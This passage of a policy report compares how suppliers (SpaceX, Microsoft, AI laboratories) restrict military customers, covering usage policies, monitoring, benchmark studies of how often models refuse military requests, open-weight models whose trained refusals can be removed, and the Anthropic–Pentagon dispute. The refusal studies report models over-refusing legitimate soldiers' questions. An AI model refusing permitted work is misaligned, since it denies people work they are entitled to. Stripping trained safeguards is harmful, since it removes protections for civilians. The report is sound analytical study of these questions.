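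The other case is more serious and more disputed. In July 2025 Reuters, citing three people familiar with the order, reported that Musk had ordered an engineer to cut Starlink coverage in 2022 in areas including Kherson, which Ukraine was trying to retake (Deccan Herald, *Musk ordered shutdown of Starlink satellite service as Ukraine retook territory*, 2025). The affected area included Beryslav, where Ukrainian troops were trying to surround a Russian force (Kyiv Independent, *Musk ordered Starlink shutdown during Ukraine's 2022 Kherson counteroffensive, Reuters reports*). SpaceX called the reporting inaccurate. The sources were anonymous, and some could not remember the exact date (Reuters, in Insurance Journal, 2025). Russia retreated from the city of Kherson in November 2022 anyway, so if Musk did give the order, it delayed Ukraine's advance at most.

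SpaceX's limits on drones are better documented because the company announced them. In February 2023 its president, Gwynne Shotwell, said that Starlink was never meant to be "weaponized" and that SpaceX had taken steps to stop Ukraine from controlling drones with it (Roulette, 2023, *SpaceX curbed Ukraine's use of Starlink internet for drones*). Those steps either had little effect or did not last, since by 2026 Ukraine was flying drones that carried terminals for Starshield, SpaceX's military version of the service. The geographical limits lasted longer. In the summer of 2026 Musk still allowed Ukraine to use Starlink throughout its territory, including the parts Russia occupied, but not inside Russia (Fortune, 2026). President Volodymyr Zelensky asked Donald Trump to change this in July. The Kyiv Independent found conflicting accounts of whether the obstacle was Musk or the White House.

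Meduza's *How Ukraine's military uses Starlink* (2026) reports that Ukrainian drones began losing their Starshield connections above 160 km/h on the morning of 14 October. The next day, it says, the threshold fell to between 60 and 80 km/h before rising again. SpaceX gave no warning, according to Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026). The limits disrupted both strikes and air defence. The Shahed, Russia's most common long-range attack drone, cruises at about 180 km/h, so an interceptor that loses its connection at 160 km/h will struggle to catch one.

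Two American officials and a Western one told Reuters that the order had come from inside the White House, which was then pressing Ukraine to stop attacking Russian oil refineries (The Straits Times, *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House*, 2026). Another senior official denied that Trump had asked for it, and the White House blamed a "technical malfunction" (h.ua, *White House ordered limits on SpaceX Starshield service for Ukraine, sources say*, 2026). About a week later, Musk said that he was behind the restriction, in an Associated Press story listed by PBS. The officials who spoke to Reuters and Musk could both be right if the White House asked for the restriction and Musk agreed, but a technical fault is hard to reconcile with Musk's statement.

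SpaceX lifted the limits after a backlash and reimposed them in November, according to *Ukraine May Have Found Its Starlink Replacement* (Axe, 2026). Ukraine was by then looking at another satellite system, but at the end of November 2026, more than three and a half years after Shotwell's remarks, it still depended on SpaceX.

### SpaceX's limits on Russia

SpaceX never sold Starlink in Russia, but by 2024 Russian troops were using terminals that intermediaries had bought in third countries and registered under other people's names. In late 2025 the troops began attaching terminals to attack drones, which made the drones harder to jam and let operators steer them by live video. The Insider describes strikes 50 to 250 kilometres behind the front, including one on a passenger train.

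SpaceX then worked with the Ukrainian government to restrict use of the terminals. By 31 January 2026, terminals over Ukraine had stopped working above 90 km/h, except those on the Ukrainian army's Starshield accounts. Ukraine's defence ministry drew up a whitelist of legitimate terminals, and on 5 February SpaceX cut off the rest, according to OSW (2026), a research institute in Warsaw.

Russian soldiers looked for ways around the Starlink block. *How Will the Loss of Starlink and Telegram Impact Russia's Military?* (Kolomychenko, 2026) describes attempts to pay Ukrainians to register terminals, and the possibility of changing serial numbers. In July, a Ukrainian airborne officer said that Russians were still using Starlink, but only in isolated cases (RBC-Ukraine, *Росіяни хитрі. У ДШВ розповіли, чи використовує ворог Starlink на фронті*). Most units fell back on radio, fibre-optic cable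 and slower satellites.

The Starlink cut-off seems to have hurt Russia's war effort, but not decisively, and analysts disagree somewhat about how much. The Institute for the Study of War found that it was already reducing Russia's ability to hit Ukrainian supply lines. Analysts quoted in *1 Month In, How Has Starlink Shutdown Impacted Russia's War Effort?* (Kitachayev, 2026) said it had caused more trouble than Russia's leaders would admit. Kolomychenko expected inefficiency but no collapse of command, and OSW reported further Russian advances in the same bulletin that covered the cut-off.

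Russia's replacement is Rassvet, its own network of low-orbit satellites. *Russia's Starlink rival Rassvet is operational over Ukraine* (bne IntelliNews) reported that it was working there by August 2026, though not continuously. In October, *As Starlink Falters for Ukraine, Russia's Rival Rassvet Network Is Already Flying* (Kirichenko, 2026) found that the network was small and partly broken but already steering drones. In November, Ukrainian intelligence said Russia was using it for military communications, according to *Russia using own version of Starlink for military comms over Ukraine* (Flynn, 2026). A partial substitute therefore took about six months from February, and would have taken much longer if Russian engineers had not already been working on Rassvet for years.

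### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Unit 8200 is the Israeli army's electronic intelligence unit. From 2022 it reportedly stored recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, because its own computers could not hold an entire population's calls. In May 2025, after protests by employees, Microsoft (2025) said it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to target or harm people in Gaza.

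On 6 August *The Guardian* and two Israeli partners published an investigation of the recordings, and nine days later Microsoft announced a new review. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told staff in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the story and had disabled some of the ministry's cloud storage and AI services. Microsoft's terms forbid using its products for mass surveillance of civilians. Its investigators worked from Microsoft's own financial accounts, documents and emails, and did not look at what the unit had stored because they considered it private to the customer. Smith thanked *The Guardian* for its reporting, which drew on sources with information that Microsoft could not get.

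By then most of the important data was probably gone. Unit 8200 seems to have moved the store, which held as much as 8,000 terabytes, out of Microsoft's Dutch data centre within days of the article, according to the *Guardian* story in the Irish Examiner, *Microsoft blocks Israel's use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*. Copying that much in a week takes a steady rate of about 100 gigabits per second, which a large data centre can manage. Intelligence sources said that the unit planned to use Amazon's cloud instead, but neither Amazon nor the Israeli army answered *The Guardian*'s questions, so the destination remains unconfirmed. Berger (2025) recounts in *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role* that Israeli military officials told local reporters the unit had expected the move, had backed up its data and had lost no operational capability.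 Those officials had reason to play down the damage, but their account fits the reported timing.

In its June 2026 *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, Microsoft left these findings unchanged and promised stricter checks before it signs national security contracts. It still sells the ministry other software, cloud and AI services. According to IHRB's *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict*, the head of Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary left, and Microsoft put the subsidiary under its French management.

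### Live services and sold products

| Restriction | How the company enforced it | What the customer did | Time to a replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, work on Maven | Let the contract run out | Used other contractors | Nine months at most after Google left |
| DJI, sales in Russia and Ukraine | Stopped doing business there | Bought from other sellers | None needed |
| SpaceX, Ukraine's coverage and drones | Limits on location and speed | Lobbied, then looked for another system | None by the end of November 2026 |
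| SpaceX, Russia's terminals | Whitelist and speed limit | Used older links, then Rassvet | About six months for a partial one |
| Microsoft, some services to Unit 8200 | Disabled subscriptions | Moved its data first | Apparently none needed |

A live service gives its supplier control that DJI never had. Once a soldier had a drone, DJI could only impose a no-fly zone on everyone or do nothing. SpaceX could cut off Russian terminals months after their owners had paid for them. It could also restrict how terminals were used. A speed limit of 90 km/h stops most attack drones but leaves command posts and trucks connected, and SpaceX can enforce it without reading anyone's messages.

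Microsoft could also shut off its service, but doing so achieved little because Unit 8200 could go to another cloud company, whereas Starlink had no close competitor. DJI dominated the market for cheap quadcopters, so its customers had no equally good brand to turn to, but it could not shut off drones it had already sold. Google had neither advantage. Only SpaceX had both the ability to shut off its service and no close competitor, and only its customers clearly lost something they could not quickly replace. This suggests that a supplier needs both for a restriction to have much effect, but the evidence is limited to about one case for each combination.

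A supplier's ability to cut off users also depends on knowing who they are. Reports of Russian troops using Starlink appeared in 2024, but SpaceX did not disconnect them until 2026, when the Ukrainian government supplied a list of the terminals to keep connected. Microsoft did not know, or did not establish, what was in its own data centre until journalists told it. The amount of warning a customer gets matters too. Unit 8200 had seven weeks between the article and the announcement of the cut-off, and the Pentagon had nine months. Ukraine had no warning in October 2026, and several of its operations failed that day.

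### Dependence on private decisions

Many people would object that no company should have this much power over an army. Ukraine's soldiers could not vote for Musk or appeal his decisions, and some may have been surrounding an enemy force when he made one of them. Berger adds a practical worry that security agencies will stop relying on private firms, especially foreign ones, if the firms can cut them off without notice.

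Berger nevertheless sees some value in this power. Courts tend to defer to the government on national security, and an intelligence unit that has just failed to prevent an attack has a strong incentive to collect more information. An outside company may then be the only party able to stop an abuse. Berger proposes that companies publish clear rules in advance about what customers may do, and that lawmakers perhaps oversee how companies apply them.

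Published rules would answer much of the objection, because an army could plan around a limit it knew about, such as a service not working inside Russia, instead of discovering a speed limit in the middle of an operation. But neither published rules nor a supplier's promise never to refuse would remove the dependence, because foreign armies that rely on an American service depend on Washington as well as on the supplier. If the officials who spoke to Reuters were right, the October limits began with the US government, and Ukraine would have been just as exposed with a more willing company.

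A supplier's power to restrict military customers may also shrink with use. Russia has its own satellite system, Rassvet, Ukraine is looking for another system, and Unit 8200 presumably now keeps a second copy of its data. A supplier that wants its limits to last therefore has a reason to cut off service rarely.

### Refusals and deals that stay private

All four companies acted in public, so they are a poor sample. Microsoft disclosed in a footnote to its 2026 report that after the Hamas attack of October 2023 it gave the Israeli government emergency help to find hostages, approving some requests and denying others. It did not describe the requests it denied. Private refusals like these may have been more effective than the public ones, because a customer that never had a service hasn't built anything that depends on it. But they may equally have sent the customer to a competitor.

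Cases of quiet compliance are just as hard to count. A researcher at Google DeepMind told Nolan that many colleagues did not know about the 2026 Pentagon deal because management had never clearly announced it. The Maven contract was also secret from most of Google's staff until the press found out about it. If it had stayed secret, Google would probably have renewed it.

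## What frontier AI laboratories' usage policies forbid and how they are enforced

AI laboratories already do much of what Berger proposes, and publish in advance what customers may do with their products. A frontier laboratory, a company that builds the most capable AI models, typically has one usage policy for general customers and separate terms for governments, and the government terms matter more for an army.

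### The current rules

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* contains the most detailed bans. Customers may not design or produce weapons, write software for targeting or fire control, or put weapons on drones. They also may not track people without consent, and the policy gives "battlefield management" as an example of such tracking. These rules would exclude much of what an army does, but Anthropic can adjust them in government contracts to fit the customer's mission and legal powers if it judges the remaining safeguards adequate.

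The version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) in force since 20 November bans developing, buying or using weapons. It also bans national security or intelligence work that the company has not reviewed and approved. Approved customers can get exceptions case by case.

Principles that OpenAI published in July limit those exceptions. The company will not support mass domestic surveillance, the use of force without "appropriate human judgment", or attempts to evade the law or official oversight. The principles do not rule out targeting. They also do not require a person to approve each attack, as long as people have made informed decisions about the type of target, the area and the duration. A weapon that picked its own targets within those bounds might therefore be acceptable. In February OpenAI had described a simpler limit, that nobody could use its technology to direct autonomous weapons.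 OpenAI considers the two positions consistent, according to its *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026).

Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) bans illegal activity and help for violent extremists but has no separate rule for armies. Google's limits on military use are in its contract with the Pentagon. Since April 2026, the contract has allowed "any lawful government purpose" on classified networks, according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026). PYMNTS reports that the contract also has a clause against domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". But eWeek's *Google's New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over 'Irreparable Damage'* notes that Google has no right to "control or veto" lawful operational decisions.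 The military therefore seems free to decide what oversight and control are appropriate.

Meta's licence for Llama, its family of open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download), forbids military, warfare and espionage uses, but Meta has exempted US national security agencies and some allies. The 2025 policy of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, banned work on weapons of mass destruction but not military use in general. According to Fortune (2026), xAI agreed before Google did to let its models be used for "any lawful purpose" on classified networks.

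| Company | General rule | Terms for government customers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No weapons design, targeting software or battlefield management | Individual contracts can adjust the limits |
| OpenAI | No weapons work; national security use needs approval | Case-by-case exceptions, within published principles |
| Google | No illegal use; no separate military rule | Any lawful purpose, with wording on surveillance and autonomous weapons but no veto |
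| Meta (Llama) | No military, warfare or espionage use | Exemption for US agencies, their contractors and some allies |
| xAI (2025 policy) | No weapons of mass destruction; no separate military rule | Any lawful purpose |

Critics object that the companies' best-known limits do not cover the main military use of their models. Shoker and Dorsey (2026), in *Testing the Limits*, argue that a ban on fully autonomous weapons sets a very low bar, because commanders already use AI to find and rank targets that people then approve. They report that the United States attributed about 1,000 targets a day to such systems in its 2026 war with Iran, and that language models helped identify and rank them. Checking 1,000 targets for ten minutes each would take about 167 hours, or 21 people working eight-hour shifts. OpenAI warns in its principles that reviewers may lack the time to question a system's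 output, but none of the companies' published rules sets a minimum review time.

### How the rules loosened

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policies banned "military and warfare" uses by name. OpenAI removed those words that day but kept a ban on developing or using weapons. In its changelog, it said only that the revision made the policies "clearer" and added "more service-specific guidance". The company explained that some national security work suited its mission, and later gave examples such as helping DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, with cyber defence. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer, told The Intercept that the old policy had clearly disallowed military use, whereas the new one stressed flexibility and compliance with the law.

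In June 2024 Anthropic announced exceptions for selected government agencies, saying that their missions and legal powers differed from other customers'. The agencies could use Claude for lawful foreign intelligence analysis, such as uncovering covert influence campaigns or warning of possible military action. The bans on weapons, disinformation, censorship and domestic surveillance still applied to them. Anthropic's current clause no longer limits exceptions to intelligence work.

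Meta opened Llama to American national security agencies and their contractors on 4 November 2024. It argued that the United States would benefit if American open models, rather than Chinese ones, became the world standard. Three days earlier, Reuters had reported that Chinese military researchers were using Llama, so the announcement also looked like an attempt to show that Llama helped the United States.

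On 4 February 2025 Google replaced its 2018 pledge on weapons and surveillance with a promise of "appropriate human oversight" and respect for "widely accepted principles of international law", according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Two of its executives wrote that democracies should lead in AI development, as Fortune (2025) reported. In a letter published by his office, Senator Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, objected that the new language was vague.

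The new standard may still have some effect inside Google. Tom's Hardware cites a Bloomberg report that Google, after an internal ethics review, withdrew in February 2026 from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms. But outsiders can't hold Google to an internal review as they could to a published ban.

All four companies relaxed their rules within thirteen months. Several of their explanations cite rivalry with China, as Johansen and Kruck's theory would predict. Competition for government contracts explains the change equally well, since a company that refuses alone loses the business and prevents little. But OpenAI tightened its rules in October 2026, when it wrote its July principles on domestic surveillance and the use of force into its usage policies.

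### Contracts, account checks and monitoring

A ban has little effect unless the supplier can notice a breach and the contract lets it respond. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) says the company could end the agreement if the Pentagon broke the terms, although it did not expect that to happen. Outsiders usually can't read such contracts. The Intercept (2026) complained that OpenAI had released only snippets of its agreement, which left the public to trust the company and the government.

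Account checks determine who gets access. Anthropic does not serve some regions, and it forbids banned customers from returning under another account. It also runs programmes through which cybersecurity and life-science users can apply for looser safeguards. Intermediaries are a weak point, as they were for Starlink, whose terminals reached Russian troops under other people's names. OpenAI now requires platforms to get its approval before giving third parties direct access to its models.

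Suppliers can also monitor customers after granting them access. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* describes monitoring by automated systems and human reviewers. Anthropic has a team that looks for violations and can warn customers or slow down or cut off their access. The company also runs filters that block some outputs as they are generated.

A supplier sees much less when it sells through another company's cloud. Under its March 2024 terms for customers using Claude on Google's cloud, Anthropic (2024) received data on how much customers used the model, but not the content of that use. It could have seen a customer's traffic rise tenfold without knowing whether the customer was translating manuals or choosing targets.

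### How often models decline military requests

Developers also train models to refuse certain requests, whoever makes them. At least four studies since 2025 have measured how often models refuse military requests, with results ranging from almost never to almost always.

AI models refuse most clearly when asked to help commit war crimes. In *From Rogue to Safe AI*, Mavi, Găitan and Coronado (2025) wrote 322 requests for help violating the customary laws of war, such as how to disguise soldiers as civilians, and tested eight models on them. Each model refused at least 88.8% of the requests, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused them all.

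Models also refuse many questions that soldiers could legitimately ask. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) uses 221 realistic questions, written by US Army veterans, that a model might consider unsafe. Software searched each reply for phrases such as "I can't", and a separate model then judged whether the reply was a refusal, an evasion or an admission of ignorance. Among 31 public models, GPT-5.2 refused 95.2% of the questions, and Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4 each refused 45.1%. The researchers work for EdgeRunner AI, which builds military models and benefits if ordinary ones look unsuitable. The rates are also a poor guide to everyday military work, because the veterans chose questions likely to provoke refusals.

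Refusals were much rarer when researchers asked for battle plans. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 136 anonymised scenarios from conflicts since 1945. GPT-5.4 Pro refused 18.4%, and no other model refused more than 10.3%. The three closed models refused the scenarios linked to the Arab–Israeli conflict, but no model refused any of the equally violent scenarios from the former Soviet region.

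*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found hardly any refusals. It used multiple-choice questions about the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics, with violent wording removed.

| Study | Requests | Models | Share refused, by model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mavi and colleagues | 322 that violate the laws of war | 8 | 88.8–100% |
| FitzGerald and colleagues | 221 soldiers' questions likely to provoke refusals | 31 public | 25.8–98.2% |
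| Li and colleagues | 136 battle scenarios | 9 | 0.7–18.4% |
| Johns and colleagues | 519 multiple-choice questions on military rules | 21 | 0–1.7% |

GPT-5 Mini refused none of the multiple-choice questions but 94.7% of the veterans' questions. The ranking of models also changes between tests. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model, had the second-highest refusal rate on the multiple-choice test and the lowest of any public model on the veterans' questions. Wording and topic seem to affect refusals more than whether a request is military.

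Li and colleagues go further and conclude that a model's refusals are unrelated to how well its plans obey the law. Their own figures don't quite support this. Across the nine models, the refusal rate and the legal compliance rate have a correlation of about 0.7, though this may only be because the bigger models refuse more often and also comply with the law more often.

Trained refusals enforce a usage policy imprecisely, because the policy treats customers differently but a model usually cannot distinguish a sergeant from a militia member. A supplier can address this by building a separate version for approved customers. According to Gizmodo, Anthropic developed Claude Gov for intelligence agencies, and the company said in June 2025 that these models refused less often when handling classified material. Tests of public models may therefore reveal little about the models soldiers use.

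### What a supplier can see and stop on a classified network

A classified network has no connection to the public internet, so a company cannot monitor it in the ordinary way and sees only what the customer allows. Under its agreement with the Pentagon, OpenAI runs its models on cloud servers with its own filters, which it can update, and some of its engineers and researchers have security clearances. OpenAI says this lets it check for itself whether the military crosses its limits. It does not supply models for "edge devices" (machines in the field, such as drones), where it would have much less control.

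Google appears to have kept less control over its safety settings than OpenAI has. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reports that Google has to change them if the government asks, whereas OpenAI says it has "full discretion" over its own.

The text of a request may not reveal its purpose, which limits what OpenAI's filters can catch. Someone who asks a model to rank fifty trucks by fuel capacity could be planning deliveries or an air strike. In its principles, OpenAI accepts that its visibility in sensitive settings may "appropriately be limited" and expects government officials with the right access to oversee high-risk uses.

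How much one can rely on those officials is debatable. Conn (2025), in *The Role of “Everyone Else” in the International Effort Toward Responsible AI*, argues that militaries are among the most cautious adopters of new systems and want technical advice, so developers who work with them have more say than those who stay away. This is plausible for reliability, which officers care about too. But Shoker and Dorsey report that the Pentagon's centre for protecting civilians shrank from roughly 40 staff to nine during 2025, and a developer's advice is worth less if there are fewer people whose job is to act on it.

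A supplier can also withhold its next model. Models improve so quickly that an army left with an old one would soon notice the difference, unless another company sold it something better. The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said after the Google deal that avoiding dependence on a single vendor was a priority.

### Open-weight models

A company that publishes a model's weights gives up most of these controls. Anyone can run the model on their own computers, so the company has no accounts to check or traffic to monitor. Users can also remove the refusals trained into the model. The licence still applies, but the threat of a lawsuit is unlikely to deter a foreign army.

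The best-known case is ChatBIT, a tool for gathering intelligence and supporting military decisions. Reuters reported in November 2024 that Chinese researchers, some from the army's Academy of Military Science, had built it from an early Llama model with 13 billion parameters. Meta replied that any use by the Chinese army was unauthorised, and that one outdated model was irrelevant when China was investing so heavily in AI. The second argument has some merit, because the researchers used only about 100,000 military dialogues to adapt the model and there is no public evidence that the army put ChatBIT into service. Still, Meta could do nothing about the breach of its licence after learning of it.

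Chinese forces have since turned to Chinese open-weight models, which no American licence covers. In October 2025 Reuters found that about a dozen Chinese army procurement notices from that year mentioned DeepSeek. Norinco, a state-owned arms maker, had already presented a military vehicle that used DeepSeek.

American firms also build military models from published weights. EdgeRunner based one on gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and another on a model from the French company Mistral. OpenAI's approval rule covers its services, so it does not apply to a copy on someone else's computer. FitzGerald and colleagues found that the military model based on gpt-oss-20b still refused 96.7% of the veterans' questions, compared with 97.0% for the original, while the one based on Mistral's model refused 33.8%. Refusals can evidently survive further training that isn't designed to remove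 them.

Replacing a closed model with an open one can make military use less lawful as well as harder to control. In tests by Li and colleagues, three closed models complied with the laws of war 85% to 92% of the time, and three large open models 76% to 82%. Small models that fit on a laptop complied 31% to 39% of the time and often approved strikes on hospitals or civilian areas. When the researchers compressed one of these small models to run faster, its score fell from 31% to 7.5%. An army that can run large models loses little by switching, but a poorly equipped army that loses access to a closed model might end up using one that is much more dangerous to civilians.

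### Historical parallels

The written rules most resemble the 1899 declaration on gas. Military lawyers can interpret "appropriate human oversight" at least as loosely as Haber interpreted the words "sole object" in it. However, an AI company that detects a breach can end the service on its own, which no signatory could do.

Account checks resemble the Australia Group's licensing of chemicals because both can allow one buyer and refuse another for the same product. Van Anraat evaded the chemical controls by acting as a middleman, and a reseller of model access could do the same. Evasion may be harder to detect with models, because a small planning staff might need only a few accounts, whereas a chemical weapons programme needs tonnes of precursors, which are hard to hide.

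SpaceX's limits on Starlink are the closest parallel to monitoring how customers use a language model, but requests to a model contain no signal as simple as a terminal's speed. A supplier that sees only the volume of traffic is in a position closer to that of Microsoft, which learned from journalists what Unit 8200 was storing.

Trained refusals resemble the 40-bit limit on exported encryption in that the general public gets a restricted product and approved customers can get a less restricted one. But the strength of refusals is harder to measure precisely, because a model's behaviour on one set of military questions is a poor guide to its behaviour on another, whereas an engineer could calculate what it would take to break a 40-bit key.

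A supplier has more control over a model that runs on its own servers, as SpaceX does with Starlink, than over one on the customer's hardware, which is like a drone that DJI has already sold. But Starlink's customers had no close substitute, whereas the Pentagon has alternatives because at least three AI companies have agreed to supply its classified networks.

Open-weight release most closely resembles the publication of PGP, because nobody can recall the copies. The comparison is weaker for later versions, since programmers anywhere could improve PGP but few organisations can train a new frontier model. A company that stops publishing can therefore let its old models become outdated, but this would restrain armies only if other developers stopped too. Military users of DeepSeek's models, for example, did not need further releases from Meta.

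## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon as a test

Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War is probably the best-documented case of an AI laboratory keeping its limits after a military customer told it to drop them. The two sides' emails and memos became evidence in a lawsuit. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

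### From the contract to the removal order

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, through other companies' platforms. Anthropic's usage policy for this work allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. At first the Pentagon did not treat these two prohibitions as a danger. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

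That autumn the two sides began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, a department platform. The department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions.

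Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a finding that a supplier's product endangers national security systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide Claude without the limits. Lin later pointed out that the first threat treated the company as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential.

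Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave departments such as War six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal determination on 3 March, relying on two laws. On 5 March the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, by 1 September.

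### What the emails show

Amodei had been negotiating by email since 4 December with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Their emails became public on 30 June, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic*. Michael asked Anthropic to trust the department and its "principle of all lawful use cases". Amodei answered on 15 January, explaining in detail the limits he wanted. He wrote that these limits came from Anthropic's knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and that he was not second-guessing how the department ran its operations. He also offered more than once to help the department move to another supplier.

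The two sides disagree about one of Anthropic's offers. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told him on 4 December that the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. He described this as a demand for an "approval role in the operational decision chain". Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had asked for any say over operations beyond the usage policy. Both descriptions could be accurate. Allowing exceptions by telephone is more generous than a flat ban, but an officer in the middle of an operation would have to wait for a company's permission.

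On 2 March Michael wrote a memo calling Anthropic a "hostile party" and an unacceptable threat to national security. Hegseth signed the designation the next day. On the morning of 4 March, in the last email that Lin cites, Michael told Amodei that he had reviewed the latest draft contract with his lawyers and wrote, "I think we are very close here". Lin took this as a sign that the department did not really fear sabotage. The email also suggests that the remaining disagreement over wording was smaller than either side's public statements implied.

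### The Pentagon's case

Hegseth's main objection was that Anthropic wanted "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Congress and the courts decide what the armed forces may lawfully do, and voters can remove the politicians who direct them but have no such power over Anthropic. Amodei accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. The department could reply that forbidding a lawful use is a military decision, however few uses the company forbids. If every supplier did the same, an army that bought models from five companies could have to follow five different sets of rules.

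The department also argued that a supplier's limits could make an operation fail. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that restrictions Anthropic had built into Claude had more than once kept the model from doing what government users asked. Michael also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), news reports in the court record link this to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Michael wrote that the episode made him doubt whether the software would keep working.

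A commander has good reason to worry about this even if the supplier is honest, because it is unclear what "lethal autonomous warfare" covers. The term might or might not include a ship's guns that fire automatically at an approaching aircraft, and nobody wants to settle that question during an attack.

The operational argument is stronger than the evidence for it. The best-known refusals happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix them. Before the designation, Amodei had told the department that Anthropic did not object to Claude's use in the operation abroad. Anthropic also gave the court unrebutted evidence that it cannot see the department's prompts, or change or switch off a model once it is in place. The department tests each new model before using it. By the time of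 Lin's ruling, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands.

The department could still worry about future models, because Anthropic trains each new version and a military that refused every update would soon fall behind. But that worry applies to any company that trains a model.

### Anthropic's case

Anthropic gave different reasons for its two limits. Its objection to autonomous weapons was mainly technical. It believed that Claude could not conduct lethal autonomous warfare reliably. Language models make mistakes that their developers cannot fully predict, and these mistakes are more dangerous when no person reviews a model's decision before it takes effect.

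An obvious reply is that the department can test weapons itself and has a strong reason to avoid one that hits the wrong target. Anthropic knows more about how Claude fails, but that alone would justify only a warning. To justify a ban, the company must also think the department might ignore the warning. This is plausible, because the department had recently cut most of the staff of its centre for protecting civilians.

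Amodei's objection to surveillance was that AI makes possible kinds of it that "existing law was not written to address". When analysts had to read files one at a time, lawmakers had little reason to forbid combining scattered records on millions of people, because nobody could do it. An "any lawful use" standard therefore gives the least protection where technology has changed most. Anthropic also warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

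The department could answer that if the law is out of date, Congress should change it, and that a company has no authority to do so. This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks Anthropic should have the final say. But Anthropic was refusing to supply one product for one purpose, which the government remained free to pursue with another company's model. Anyone who thinks mass surveillance is wrong can reasonably decline to help with it while Congress decides.

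Both sides accepted that the department could stop buying Claude, so the two courts had to decide what else the government may do to a company that insists on limits in its contracts. Neither had to decide whether a company may set such limits.

### Why two courts disagreed

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had relied on two laws. Lin suspended the first designation on 26 March and ruled against the government on nearly every claim on 27 August. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington that hears challenges under the second law, refused to suspend the second designation. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with the military during an active conflict. The D.C.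 Circuit ruled for the department by two votes to one on 25 September.

| | Judge Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, which began as a 2010 measure | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious functions, data extraction or other manipulation |
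| Free speech | The government retaliated against Anthropic's criticism | The department acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Fair procedure | The government should have heard Anthropic first | Hearing it afterwards was enough |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Exclusion upheld |

Part of the disagreement comes from the wording of the two laws. The narrower one concerns adversaries, and it is hard to call an American company with a Top Secret clearance an adversary. The 2018 law applies to "any person", and Katsas read its word "manipulate" as not requiring bad intent. In his view, a supplier that trains a model to refuse certain tasks controls what the model does, whatever the supplier's intentions. According to Bot Mutiny, he wrote that the D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition.

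Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the 2018 law covered only deliberate and deceptive subversion, because it lists "manipulate" after words such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". Anthropic had stated its limits openly in a contract. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported that she had called the department's decision "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May. In her dissent, she warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same treatment. She based her dissent on the meaning of the law, so she did not decide the free speech question.

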